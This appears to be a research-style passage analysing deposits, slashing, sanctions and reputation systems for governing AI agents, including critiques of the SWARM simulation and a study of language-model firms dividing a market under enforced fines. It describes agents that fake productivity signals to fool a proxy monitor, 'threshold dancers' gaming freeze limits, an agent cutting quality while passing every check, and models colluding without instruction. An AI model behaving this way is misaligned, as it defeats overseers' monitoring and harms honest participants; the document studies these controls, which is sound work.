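Let *D* be the deposit and *g* the gain from a violation. If the operator detects the violation with probability *q* and then confiscates, or *slashes*, the deposit, a cheat makes *g* − *qD* on average. An honest agent earns a surplus *s* from taking part but loses its deposit by mistake with probability *e*, so it makes *s* − *eD*. The cheat stays away if *D* is greater than *g*/*q*, and the honest agent joins if *D* is less than *s*/*e*. A deposit that achieves both exists only if:

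*g*/*q* < *s*/*e*, or equivalently *g*/*s* < *q*/*e*

The ratio *q*/*e* is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is also the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that an agent is adversarial. So an operator cannot use deposits to make up for weak evidence. It needs better evidence as the gain from cheating grows relative to the honest surplus.

Suppose *g* = $10, *s* = $2, *q* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.02. The deposit must be between $20 and $100. At $50, a cheat loses $15 on average and an honest agent makes $1. A deposit just above $20 would cost the honest agent about 40 cents on average, so the operator should stay near the lower limit, with some margin in case it has underestimated *g* or overestimated *q*.

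If *e* rises to 0.2, honest agents refuse to post more than $10 but cheats are still willing to post up to $20, so no deposit can keep cheats out and honest agents in. At $15, for example, cheats would join and honest agents would leave. With the other numbers unchanged, the range of workable deposits disappears once *e* reaches 0.1.

A non-refundable entry fee would do worse in a single round. Honest agents and cheats pay the same fee, so any fee high enough to deter a cheat with $10 to gain would also drive out honest agents with $2 to gain. Fees can work over many rounds because the cheat has to keep buying new names.

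An opportunist that can also do honest work is easier to deter. It compares *g* − *qD* with *s* − *eD* and behaves honestly if *D* exceeds (*g* − *s*)/(*q* − *e*), which is $16.67 in the first example. A deposit of $18 would therefore make these opportunists behave honestly but still attract agents that can only cheat.

A deposit also ties up money the agent's owner could use elsewhere. If this costs a fraction *r* of the deposit per round, the upper limit falls to *s*/(*e* + *r*) and the lower limit to *g*/(*q* + *r*).

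| Case (*g* = $10, *s* = $2, *q* = 0.5) | Deposit must exceed | Deposit must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.02, no cost of capital | $20 | $100 |
| *e* = 0.2, no cost of capital | $20 | $10 |
| *e* = 0.02, capital costs everyone 1% per round | $19.61 | $66.67 |
| *e* = 0.02, capital costs the cheat 1% and the honest agent 10% | $19.61 | $16.67 |

In the last case, the honest agent's owner is poor and has to borrow at a high rate, while the cheat is well funded. A deposit large enough to deter the cheat excludes the honest agent, even though the operator's evidence is as good as in the first case. Friedman and Resnick found the same problem with entry fees. In their example, a unit of money matters 100 times as much to poor members as to wealthy ones, so a fee that deters the wealthy keeps out the poor. The best available fee often excludes some honest people and still fails to deter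 the richest cheats.

A third party could post the deposit for a poor but honest agent for a small premium. It would then need its own way of telling honest agents from cheats.

Deposits are also less practical when an agent can gain a lot from a single transaction. If an agent could steal $10,000 in one transaction, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000. An honest agent with a surplus of $2 would post that much only if the chance of losing it by mistake were below 1 in 10,000, even if tying up the money cost nothing. Human approval of large transfers, described earlier, is more practical in such cases.

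### Slashing on Ethereum

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum uses deposits on a large scale, requiring each of its *validators*, the computers that propose and vote on new blocks of transactions, to stake at least 32 ether (ETH). The network slashes a validator's stake if it signs two different blocks for the same time slot or casts contradictory votes. The two signatures prove the offence, so anyone can report it, and the software imposes the penalty regardless of the validator's intentions. Friedman and Resnick considered bonds in 2001 but thought they required a central authority to decide who had misbehaved. Software can replace that authority for offences that leave this kind of proof.

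The network charges a slashed validator an initial penalty and removes it from its duties. Ethereum's Pectra upgrade of May 2025 cut the initial penalty from 1/32 of the validator's stake to 1/4,096, or from 1 ETH to about 0.008 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH. The same upgrade raised the maximum stake that counts for one validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH. The old rate would have discouraged owners from combining their validators, because a single mistake by a validator with the maximum stake would have cost 64 ETH instead of 0.5 ETH.

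About 18 days later, the network applies a *correlation penalty*. It adds up the stake of all validators slashed within a window of about 36 days, divides it by the total stake, and multiplies by three. Each slashed validator loses that fraction of its own stake. A validator slashed alone loses almost nothing at this stage. If validators with 1% of the total stake are slashed in the same window, each loses 3% of its stake, or 0.96 ETH out of 32. If they hold a third of the total stake, they lose everything.

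The design assumes that honest mistakes are usually isolated, whereas a serious attack needs a large share of the validators at once. A single rule can therefore treat probable accidents and probable attacks differently. Splitting a stake into more validators doesn't reduce the correlation penalty if they all take part in the attack, because the penalty depends on the total amount slashed.

But honest faults can also be correlated. An honest operator typically gets into trouble by starting a backup machine while the original is still running, so that both sign with the same key. A company that manages thousands of validators can repeat this mistake across all of them, and a bug in popular software can affect many companies. AI agents that share a model would have the same problem. If one update causes hundreds of honest agents to break a rule in the same week, a correlation penalty would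 punish them as though they had conspired. It would also be too lenient towards an agent that steals a large sum by itself. The method suits offences that need many agents, such as rigged votes or price-fixing, provided whoever runs the system can rule out a common fault.

Splitting becomes a bigger problem when one deposit secures several services. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider) analyses systems in which validators reuse their stake this way. Suppose an attacker has staked 200 ETH but needs only 100 ETH for an attack. It would lose all 200 if it held the stake under one name, but only 100 if it split the stake evenly between two names and attacked with one.

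Confiscating only the amount that the attack needed means that keeping stake aside no longer saves anything, but it lets an attacker lose less by splitting the attacking stake across several names. Suppose an attacker uses 150 ETH where 100 would do. Under the paper's version of this rule, each attacking name gets a discount equal to the 50 ETH excess. One name would lose 100 ETH, but two names with 75 ETH each would lose only 25 apiece, or 50 in total. Taking the same fraction of stake from every attacking name closes this loophole, but it doesn't always remove the advantage of keeping some stake out of the attack. Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule can prevent both kinds of splitting in every case. Splitting gave no advantage in random networks where all connections were equally likely, but it could when the network had two groups with different patterns of connection.

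A marketplace that requires a separate deposit for every agent is less exposed to fake identities, since someone who creates 100 of them has to make 100 deposits. An honest company with 100 agents has to do the same.

### Applying the theory to AI agents

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that economists' tools for delegation also apply to language-model agents. They consider a supervising agent that assigns tasks to other agents and combines the results. The supervisor is the principal, like an employer with staff. It cannot see everything the other agents have read, and their stated reasons may not match how they reached a decision. An agent with aims of its own may use this private information against the supervisor.

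Rauba and colleagues distinguish *adverse selection*, in which an agent conceals what kind of agent it is before it gets the job, from *moral hazard*, in which it conceals what it does afterwards. Screening addresses the first, and monitoring or payment by results addresses the second. They illustrate payment by results with a mine owner who cannot see how hard a worker tries. Effort raises the chance of a rich find from one-third to two-thirds. A $100 bonus paid only for a rich find persuades the worker to make the effort, and the owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. A slashable deposit addresses both problems, because it keeps some cheats from joining and gives those who join a reason to behave.

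The argument depends on agents responding to incentives. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deceived their overseers when their goals conflicted, and infer that models can act strategically. The experiments don't show that a model will weigh a 50% chance of losing $50 against a $10 gain. The deposit usually belongs to the agent's owner, and the agent may not know about it. Even then, the deposit can influence which agents the owner deploys and how carefully the owner supervises them.

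In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the methods that governments and companies use against cartels into sanctions, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose an equivalent of each for AI agents. Sanctions could lower an agent's reward or trust score, remove abilities such as access to a communication channel, or restrict its participation, in graduated steps up to a permanent ban. The World Bank already bars companies caught in collusion from its projects. In one case from Madagascar, the ban lasted two years.

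They cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) as evidence that penalties can work. In it, two competing platforms used pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Without intervention, the programs reliably learned to keep prices high. A penalty on any platform that charged more than the market average reduced collusion, almost to zero when the penalty was large. This rule doesn't identify who is colluding, so an honest platform with unusually high costs could also pay the penalty.

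Idowu and colleagues identify several obstacles, three of which bear directly on whether a sanction can be selective.

*Attribution* is difficult because agents can learn to collude without anyone telling them to. Investigators can trace a human cartel to particular people and meetings, but they may not be able to show which part of an agent's training led to a high price, or whether the agent meant to coordinate. In the deposit formula, poor attribution lowers *q* and raises *e*, which narrows the range from both ends.

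*Identity fluidity* is a form of whitewashing in which it is unclear whether the model is new. After a sanction on "Model A", its developer can change 1% of the model's parameters and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Nobody has agreed how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. Deposits partly avoid this question, because an operator that already holds the money for Model A can keep it and require a new deposit for Model A.1 without deciding whether the two are the same.

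The *boundary problem* is how to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation. Two delivery agents that share a route may be saving fuel or dividing up the market. If the rule is vague, agents that cooperate innocently will sometimes lose their deposits, which has the chilling effect Kaplow described. In the worked example, no deposit would work if the rule were vague enough to raise mistaken slashing from 2% to 20%.

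A reward for the first colluder to confess could help with attribution. Such offers can be powerful against human cartels. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues suggest that agents could similarly earn immunity by handing over their logs, with smaller rewards for those that report later. If this raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the minimum deposit would fall from $20 to $12.50. The method requires colluders with separate interests, so it would do little against agents that all work for the same owner.

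### When the principal is the adversary

In Rauba and colleagues' model, success means achieving the principal's aims, and the danger is that an agent will depart from them. But a swindler's agents may be perfectly obedient, in which case making them more loyal would increase the harm.

The marketplace operator therefore has to treat the swindler as the party with hidden intentions and the agents as the swindler's tools, which may be replaceable or unaware of the plan.

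A deposit can deter the swindler if the money is its own, but the operator may misjudge how much the swindler stands to gain. A cheat that sells junk for profit might gain $10, and a deposit of just over $20 would deter it. If a rival marketplace secretly pays $1,000 for the same act, the deposit would have to exceed $2,000. The operator can see the junk file but not the payment. Like a fine, a deposit does not deter a principal that wants to cause damage at any price.

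Patient principals can also exploit a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick assumed that members do not know when they will leave, because members who knew would have a reason to cheat just before they left. But a swindler can choose when to leave, and could run an agent honestly for a year, use its record to win a large job, then steal the proceeds and abandon the name. If the marketplace lets owners sell their agents' accounts, the swindler could buy a good record instead of earning one.

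An adversarial principal could turn sanctions against honest agents. It could plant false evidence against a competitor or trick the competitor's agents into breaking a rule, and then report them. A bounty for informers would make this more profitable. Under correlation penalties, tricking many agents at once would increase each agent's loss. *Governance by Design* argues that sanctions in open agent societies must withstand deliberate manipulation from the start.

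An operator that cannot observe a principal's motives can still limit how much its agent can steal. With a $50 deposit and a 50% chance of detection, the operator could let an agent handle at most $25 at a time until a longer record or a larger deposit justified a higher limit. This cap would make theft unprofitable on average for any principal interested only in the stolen money, but it would also keep honest newcomers out of larger jobs.

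## Simulations with scripted agents

The formulas so far cover one control at a time and take its error rates as given. A simulation can run several controls at once on a population that includes planted offenders. Most agents in the simulations below are *scripted*, meaning that each follows a routine its programmer wrote, such as doing careful work or doing as much harm as possible. Scripted agents take little compute to run, and the experimenter knows which ones are honest. But no fine can deter an agent whose script ignores its profits, which explains several of the results.

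### How SWARM scores an interaction

In SWARM, the framework that Aiersilan and Savitt built, one agent proposes an interaction and another accepts or rejects it. Every interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but the controls have to rely on indirect signals, as they would in a real marketplace. SWARM combines four signals into a *proxy score* between −1 and +1:

*v* = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement

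Task progress has double weight because it is the only direct measure of the outcome. The rework signal is +1 if nobody had to redo the work, −0.4 after one redo, and close to −1 after several. The checks signal falls when a verifier rejects the work or flags a misused tool. Engagement rises and falls with the other party's activity.

An S-shaped formula then converts the score into *p*, the estimated probability that the interaction is beneficial:

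*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*kv*)), with *k* = 2

Suppose an honest agent makes progress of 0.8, the average in its script, with no redos, no rejections and no change in engagement. Its score is 0.32 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.72, so *p* is 0.81. If a bug causes one redo and one rejection, the score drops to 0.32 and *p* to 0.65.

The value of *p* also determines what the two parties earn. The interaction's expected surplus is *S* = *ps*⁺ − (1 − *p*)*s*⁻, where *s*⁺ is the gain if it is beneficial and *s*⁻ the loss if it is harmful. Its expected harm to others is *E* = (1 − *p*)*h*. The agent that proposed the interaction receives:

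θ*S* − τ − *c* − ρ*E* + *wr*

Here θ is its share of the surplus, τ is any payment to the other party, *c* is the cost of the controls, and ρ is the share of the harm it must pay for. The last term rewards a good reputation *r* with weight *w*. The other party receives the payment and the rest of the surplus, and has its own costs, harm charge and reputation term.

In the baseline scenario, *s*⁺ is 2, *s*⁻ is 1, *h* is 2, and the parties split the surplus equally. The honest interaction with *p* = 0.81 gives each party about 0.71 and causes 0.38 of expected harm. If ρ is 1, each party bears the full 0.38 and keeps 0.33, before any other costs or reputation reward.

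SWARM's main safety measure is *toxicity*, the average of 1 − *p* over accepted interactions. The *quality gap* is the average *p* of accepted interactions minus the average *p* of rejected ones. A negative gap means that agents accept worse interactions, on average, than they reject.

Toxicity is easy to misread. With *k* = 2, *p* stays between 0.12 and 0.88, so even a flawless market has a toxicity of 0.12. Toxicity is also an average, so it doesn't reflect the number of interactions. A control that halved the number of both good and bad interactions would halve the total harm but leave toxicity unchanged.

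### What the score misses

The agents' scripts differ mainly in the signals they produce:

- **Honest** agents make average progress of 0.8 and rarely need to redo anything.
- **Opportunistic** agents make average progress of 0.4, with wide variation and about one redo per interaction.
- **Deceptive** agents achieve nothing, but keep redos low and engagement high in order to look productive.
- **Adversarial** agents set tasks back and attract many rejections.
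- **Cautious** agents deal only with partners that have a clean history. A variant, the cautious reciprocator, also treats partners as they have treated it.

The other types are the adaptive adversary and the threshold dancer described earlier.

Deceptive agents are the hardest for a selective control to handle. A deceptive agent that makes no progress but avoids redos and rejections and achieves full engagement has a score of 0.6, which gives it a *p* of 0.77. The honest agent with a bug has a *p* of only 0.65, so any control based on *p* would treat it more harshly than the deceptive agent. Toxicity would not reveal the mistake, because SWARM calculates it from the same *p*.

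Changing the weights could correct this. In one alternative that Aiersilan and Savitt tested, giving task progress a weight of 0.8 lowers the deceptive agent's *p* to 0.60 and raises the faulty agent's to 0.78. In a real market, though, a deceptive agent might be able to fake progress too.

The weights also affect how selective the harm charge is. In the sensitivity tests, the ratio of adversarial agents' average charge to honest agents' fell from the earlier 3.5 to 2.7 with equal weights and rose to 7.2 with the heavy weight on progress. These ratios are rough, because the average *p* reported for adversarial agents (0.098 with the default weights and 0.034 with the heavy weight) is below 0.12, the lowest value the published formula allows.

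In a companion experiment with language models, agents instructed to be safe scored slightly worse on toxicity than others because the scoring program misclassified their cautious, watchful language as uncooperative.

### Seven controls

SWARM calls its controls *levers*. Several have a blanket part and a part that depends on conduct.

| Lever | What it does | Where the burden falls |
|---|---|---|
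| Transaction tax | takes a percentage of the payment in each interaction | blanket |
| Reputation decay | multiplies every reputation by λ after each epoch, a fixed number of steps | blanket |
| Random audit | inspects interactions at random and penalizes violations | blanket inspection, conduct-triggered penalty |
| Staking | requires a deposit and confiscates part of it after a violation | blanket deposit, conduct-triggered slashing |
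| Circuit breaker | freezes an agent whose recent toxicity or number of violations exceeds a limit | conduct-triggered |
| Harm charge | bills the parties for a share ρ of the expected harm | conduct-triggered, in proportion to 1 − *p* |
| Collusion detection | penalizes pairs of agents that interact abnormally often | conduct-triggered, based on patterns |

Despite its name, this circuit breaker stops individual agents, unlike the market-wide halts on stock exchanges.

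Aiersilan and Savitt tested five of the levers by *ablation*, changing one setting at a time. They left out staking and collusion detection. They ran each setting five times with different random seeds, which determine the simulation's chance events. Welfare is the agents' total payoff.

| Lever | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm charge (ρ) | 0 | 0.315 | 262 |
| | 0.5 | 0.315 | 97 |
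| | 1 | 0.315 | −68 |
| Transaction tax | 0% | 0.294 | 136 |
| | 10% | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Freeze limit | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| | 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| | 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |
| Share of interactions audited | 0% | 0.299 | 112 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 107 |
| Reputation decay (λ) | 0.70 | 0.303 | 108 |
| | 1 (no decay) | 0.292 | 118 |

The harm charge has its own starting point, so its welfare figures are not comparable with the others.

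A 30% tax reduced welfare by almost half, and toxicity rose slightly. The payoff equations subtract the tax but don't credit it to anyone, so part of the loss is money that a real operator would have collected. The toxicity result contradicts the documentation of the SWARM software package, which lists "reduce exploitation" as an effect of the tax.

Auditing half of all interactions made almost no difference. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that a low audit rate already deters as much as auditing can, or that the penalty is too small. A simpler explanation is that the scripted agents don't respond to penalties.

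The best result came with no reputation decay, although the differences are modest given only five runs. A mechanical explanation is that reputation is part of the payoff equation, so decay lowers the payoff of agents with good records. If offenders have negative scores, decay also shrinks their penalty. Aiersilan and Savitt instead suggest that decay discourages agents that have built up trust, but scripted agents cannot become discouraged.

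**Freezing.** The circuit breaker was the only one of the five levers that clearly reduced toxicity when tightened. Lowering its limit from 0.65 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 0.027, or 8%, which is about four times the standard error. Toxicity could not have fallen to zero, because even an honest agent averages about 0.19 going by its script, or 0.26 going by the sensitivity tests. The freeze therefore achieved between a fifth and two-fifths of the possible reduction.

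A limit of 0.20 is close to or below the average for honest agents, so it probably froze many of them. Welfare was 74% lower than at the loosest limit, and toxicity was the highest in the test, presumably because the freeze removed so much good work. Aiersilan and Savitt refer to "minimal toxicity gains" at low limits, but their table shows that toxicity got worse. The same rule was more or less selective depending on where the limit lay relative to ordinary honest behaviour.

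### Why the harm charge looks worse than it is

According to Aiersilan and Savitt, raising the harm charge ρ to its maximum lowers welfare from 262 to −68 and leaves toxicity unchanged. Welfare falls by almost exactly 33 for every 0.1 increase in ρ. The agents kept interacting in the same way even when they were losing money, so a single run without the charge, with the charge subtracted afterwards, would have given the same figures.

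The fall in welfare also appears to count the harm twice, since at ρ = 1 the full harm is deducted from each of the two parties' payoffs. The total deduction is about 1.26 times what welfare would be without it. The payoff equations imply a ratio of about 1.2 if the full harm is deducted from both parties, and 0.6 if it is deducted only once.

On this reading, the charge counts the harm exactly once at ρ = 0.5, where welfare is 97. Because the agents behaved the same way at every setting, 97 is the better estimate of the market's net value at all of them. The harm to others is left out of the 262 figure and subtracted twice in the −68 figure.

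The SWARM project's website reports a related result, which it calls the "purity paradox". Populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones. The website attributes this to how the simulation accounts for harm, and says the effect disappears once ρ reaches 0.5. Below that level, the welfare total leaves out some of the harm, so a population that does more harm can appear better off.

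### Did strict governance achieve nothing?

The paper's main comparison is between a baseline scenario with no controls and a "strict governance" scenario with a 10% tax, a freeze limit of 0.35, a 25% audit rate and reputation decay of 0.85. Toxicity was 0.300 in both scenarios, but welfare fell 40% under strict governance, from 181 to 109. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the controls greatly reduce welfare without improving safety.

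But the scenarios also differ in their agents and payoffs.

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 of 5 | 3 of 7 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to others | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The strict scenario has a smaller share of honest agents, so keeping toxicity at the baseline level could count as a success. Total welfare is also hard to compare, because the strict scenario has more agents and larger gains from good work, which should raise welfare, but also larger losses from bad work.

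The ablations are better evidence because they keep the strict scenario's agents and payoffs. With a freeze limit too loose to matter, toxicity was 0.327 and welfare was 147. The limit of 0.35 reduced toxicity to 0.300 and welfare to 109, a 26% fall in welfare. Removing the tax would have raised welfare from 109 to 136 and slightly reduced toxicity. In this simulation, then, the blanket tax only did harm, while the conduct-triggered freeze improved safety but reduced welfare.

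The published results don't show which agents lost welfare. The appendices give the average *p* for honest and adversarial agents but not their welfare, so nobody can calculate a burden ratio. In the strict scenario, an interaction adds to the parties' surplus only if *p* is above 0.375. Freezing an adversarial agent should therefore raise total welfare, because its interactions reduce surplus. Since welfare fell, the freeze must also have stopped productive interactions. These could have come from honest agents, opportunists, or deceptive agents that looked productive.

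The missing breakdown should be easy to produce, because SWARM logs every interaction and its package includes an example notebook that shows each agent's payoff.

### Agents that adjust to the limit

Some of SWARM's scripts do respond to controls in a limited way. A threshold dancer, for example, can do as much harm as the freeze limit allows. If honest agents average a toxicity of 0.26 and the limit is 0.35, a dancer can do about a third more harm per interaction than an honest agent without being frozen. A harm charge leaves no such margin, because the charge rises with every increase in expected harm.

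The scenario with three dancers among eight agents had a toxicity of 0.353 and the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, at 355, but it failed the success criteria in every run. The freeze limit in that scenario was 0.80, and 0.353 is the average toxicity for the whole market, although Aiersilan and Savitt say that the dancers stayed just below a limit of about 0.35. In their appendix, they instead describe the dancers as aiming for a *p* slightly above the limit. With a limit of 0.80, this would make the dancers better behaved than the average honest agent. The logic of threshold dancing is sound, but this scenario is weak evidence for how much harm it does.

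In a companion study, one agent gradually cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions while the quality of its work declined. It still passed every pass-or-fail check, but the continuous measures, including the trend in toxicity and the quality gap, all showed the decline.

In the "adversarial red team" scenario, four of the eight agents were honest, two were adversarial, and two were adaptive adversaries. After an early period of exploitation, trading stopped completely, which Aiersilan and Savitt attribute to the safety mechanisms. Controls meant for the offenders thus also stopped the four honest agents from trading. The toxicity value of 0.308 did not reflect this because it covers only interactions that took place.

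The SWARM package's documentation reports a collapse threshold between 37.5% and 50% adversarial agents across 11 scenarios. It also reports that adjusting the controls delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and that collusion detection mattered most. The paper has no ablation of collusion detection to confirm the last claim.

### Charges need agents that can respond

A control can reduce harm by stopping offenders from acting or by giving them a reason to behave. Freezing an agent stops it regardless of its script. Taxes, audit penalties and harm charges work mainly through incentives, so only their drawbacks are visible in a population that ignores incentives. This made the ablation results almost inevitable. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their agents treat the controls only as accounting penalties, and suggest that this explains the collapse in welfare.

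The same limitation can also make controls look better than they are. Scripted honest agents don't leave the market when a charge makes their work unprofitable, so the simulation omits the chilling effect. Most of the scripted offenders don't try to evade detection either.

In a companion simulation, agents adjusted the minimum quality they would accept from a partner. Combined with a full harm charge, this reduced toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137% compared with a fixed minimum. Welfare recovered further when agents could also learn to improve their work after a rejection.

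The baseline payoffs show how this might work. If an agent accepts only interactions that leave it with a profit, ignoring reputation and side payments, its minimum *p* is:

(0.5 + 2ρ) ÷ (1.5 + 2ρ)

Without a harm charge, the agent accepts anything above 0.33. The minimum rises to 0.60 at ρ = 0.5 and to 0.71 at ρ = 1. The charge therefore gives agents a reason to refuse bad partners, so offenders lose business.

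Honest agents can lose business too. The faulty agent with a *p* of 0.65 would still find partners at ρ = 0.5 but not at ρ = 1, while a deceptive agent with a *p* of 0.77 would find them at both. The companion study does not break down its results by type, so it is unclear whether this happened. The 137% gain is also hard to interpret without the starting level, because a modest improvement on a welfare figure near zero can be a very large percentage.

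Language models can be much more cautious than SWARM's scripted agents. In another companion experiment, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, refused about 73 of 80 possible trades in a market that contained deceptive agents. An honest agent this cautious would lose most of its income even without any controls.

### Reputation and hidden votes in a shared knowledge base

In Johnson's *Deliberative Curation*, agents review proposed entries for a shared knowledge base, and a selective control reduces the influence of agents with poor records. These agents can still take part, so a mistaken judgment harms an honest agent less than a freeze would.

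Each agent's reputation is α ÷ (α + β), where α counts good outcomes and β bad ones, and both start at 1. After eight good outcomes and two bad ones, an agent has a reputation of 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. An agent's voting weight combines this figure with a second score based on how much other trusted agents trust it. Newcomers get the minimum weight, which is a form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described.

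Reputation decay also works differently here than in SWARM. While an agent is inactive, α and β shrink in the same proportion. An agent that is away for 100 rounds keeps its reputation of 0.75, but its past record counts for less. One bad outcome on its return reduces its reputation to 0.61, compared with 0.69 if it had never left. In SWARM, a decay setting of 0.95 would cut an agent's reputation by 64% over 20 epochs if it earned nothing new, even if it had done nothing wrong.

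Johnson simulated 100 scripted agents in two scenarios. The moderate-adversity scenario had 40 honest agents, 10 malicious agents, 10 broken agents, and 5 adaptive agents that built trust before exploiting it. The high-adversity scenario had 25 honest, 20 malicious, 10 broken, and 10 adaptive agents. The rest were lazy agents that approved everything, strategic agents that gamed the rules, and sycophants that copied the most reputable voter. The agents reviewed 1,000 entries over 500 rounds, with five reviewers for each entry, and Johnson repeated every configuration 30 times.

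The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good, both for the full protocol and with one part removed.

| Configuration | Moderate adversity | High adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without the cap on reputation gains | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Without sanctions | 82.6% | 80.7% |

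The most effective part of the protocol was a blanket rule that every reviewer votes without seeing the other votes, so sycophants have nothing to copy. An honest reviewer that judges each entry independently loses almost nothing. The rule did hurt contributors slightly, because under high adversity the protocol accepted 97.3% of good entries, down from 98.3%.

Reputation weights helped more when there were more bad agents, adding 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under high adversity. But the protocol treats a vote as correct if it agrees with the weighted majority, so an honest agent loses reputation when it is right and the majority is wrong. Johnson concedes that the argument that honest agents should end up with higher reputations is circular, because it assumes they already hold most of the voting weight. The results don't show how much weight each type of agent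 gained or lost.

Johnson tested the protocol on human data by replaying 202,315 ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X add context to posts. Compared with a simple majority vote, the protocol accepted about 2 unhelpful notes instead of 12, but rejected about 17 helpful notes instead of 3. It was more accurate than the majority vote for notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%) and less accurate for those with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%). Weighting by reputation seems most useful when there is little other evidence.

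The graduated sanctions had no effect because no agent accumulated enough violations to receive one. Johnson suggests that the limits were too lenient, or that reputation weighting had already dealt with the offenders. The second explanation would need more support, because a scripted malicious agent keeps misbehaving no matter how little its vote counts.

Even so, Johnson reports a false-positive rate for sanctions, defined as the share of honest and broken agents that received at least a second-level sanction. The rate is 3.3% under moderate adversity and 6.8% under high adversity, and Johnson calls both acceptable. These figures cannot be right if no sanction was ever imposed. They are also identical with sanctions switched off, so they don't measure how often the ladder would punish honest agents.

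The simulation did not isolate the effect of quarantining broken agents either. It did not measure how many of the 10 broken agents were quarantined, or how many malicious agents were quarantined with them after imitating random errors, so the claim that the protocol can tell a malfunction from an attack remains untested.

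## Experiments with language-model agents under sanctions

Unlike a scripted agent, a language model can read about a fine and change its plans. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforced sanctions stop firms run by language models from dividing a market between them. They also tested an unenforced written prohibition, so the experiment compares a rule triggered by a firm's conduct with an instruction given to every firm.

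### Two firms and two products

Each of two agents runs a firm that can make products A and B. Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. In every round, each firm chooses how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms make. Economists call this kind of competition over quantities a *Cournot market*.

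If each firm independently maximises its own profit, it makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. The agents cannot talk to each other, but they can see past quantities, prices and profits. In a 2024 experiment, Lin and colleagues found that language models could divide a market this way without being told to collude.

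Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues grade each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). The tier depends on how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with independent competition. They measure dominance by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. The sum is about 0.54 under competition and 1 when the firms divide the market completely. This is an increase of 86%, which is enough for tier 4 because that tier starts at an 80% increase.

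The market ran under three regimes. In the first, the agents were ungoverned and had only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, every prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that someone might be monitoring. The third enforced its rules through a *governance graph*, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the penalties.

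### How the controller sanctions and restores a firm

A detection program called the Oracle checks public market data against fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at the same time, output levels that stay close together for several rounds, dominance of a product, and specialisation. When the data cross its thresholds, the Oracle opens a case. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows the proposed move and then carries it out.

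A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended". A warning costs nothing. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. Suspension stops all production for a fixed period.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to good standing by keeping a clean record or earning credits. Credits require two consecutive rounds of improvement and reduce the fine by one level. The firm gets no relief while the dominance index is above 0.65. Every round, both agents receive a notice of each firm's status and how to recover.

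Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same logic as the fine for junk files. The expected sanction must at least match the extra profit from collusion, about $356 a round here. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so it would have to follow at least 56% of collusive rounds to make collusion unprofitable. A 100% fine would have to follow only 20% of them.

### What the sanctions changed

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small, fast models from 2025. Each model played against a copy of itself and against both of the others. Each of these six pairings played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

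| | No governance | Prohibition only | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier (standard deviation) | 3.10 (1.06) | 3.02 (1.05) | 1.82 (0.93) |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit of the two firms | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The 95% interval for the fall from 3.10 to 1.82 is roughly 1.0 to 1.6 tiers if all runs count as independent. Runs of the same pairing may be similar, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also compared the six pairings' averages. The sanctions reduced collusion in all six (*p* = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six pairings). The prohibition reduced it in four and increased it in two, including the pairing of GPT-5 Mini with itself, where the mean rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

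The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. Firms received nearly five fines per run on average, so the threat alone evidently did not deter them, and many improved only after paying.

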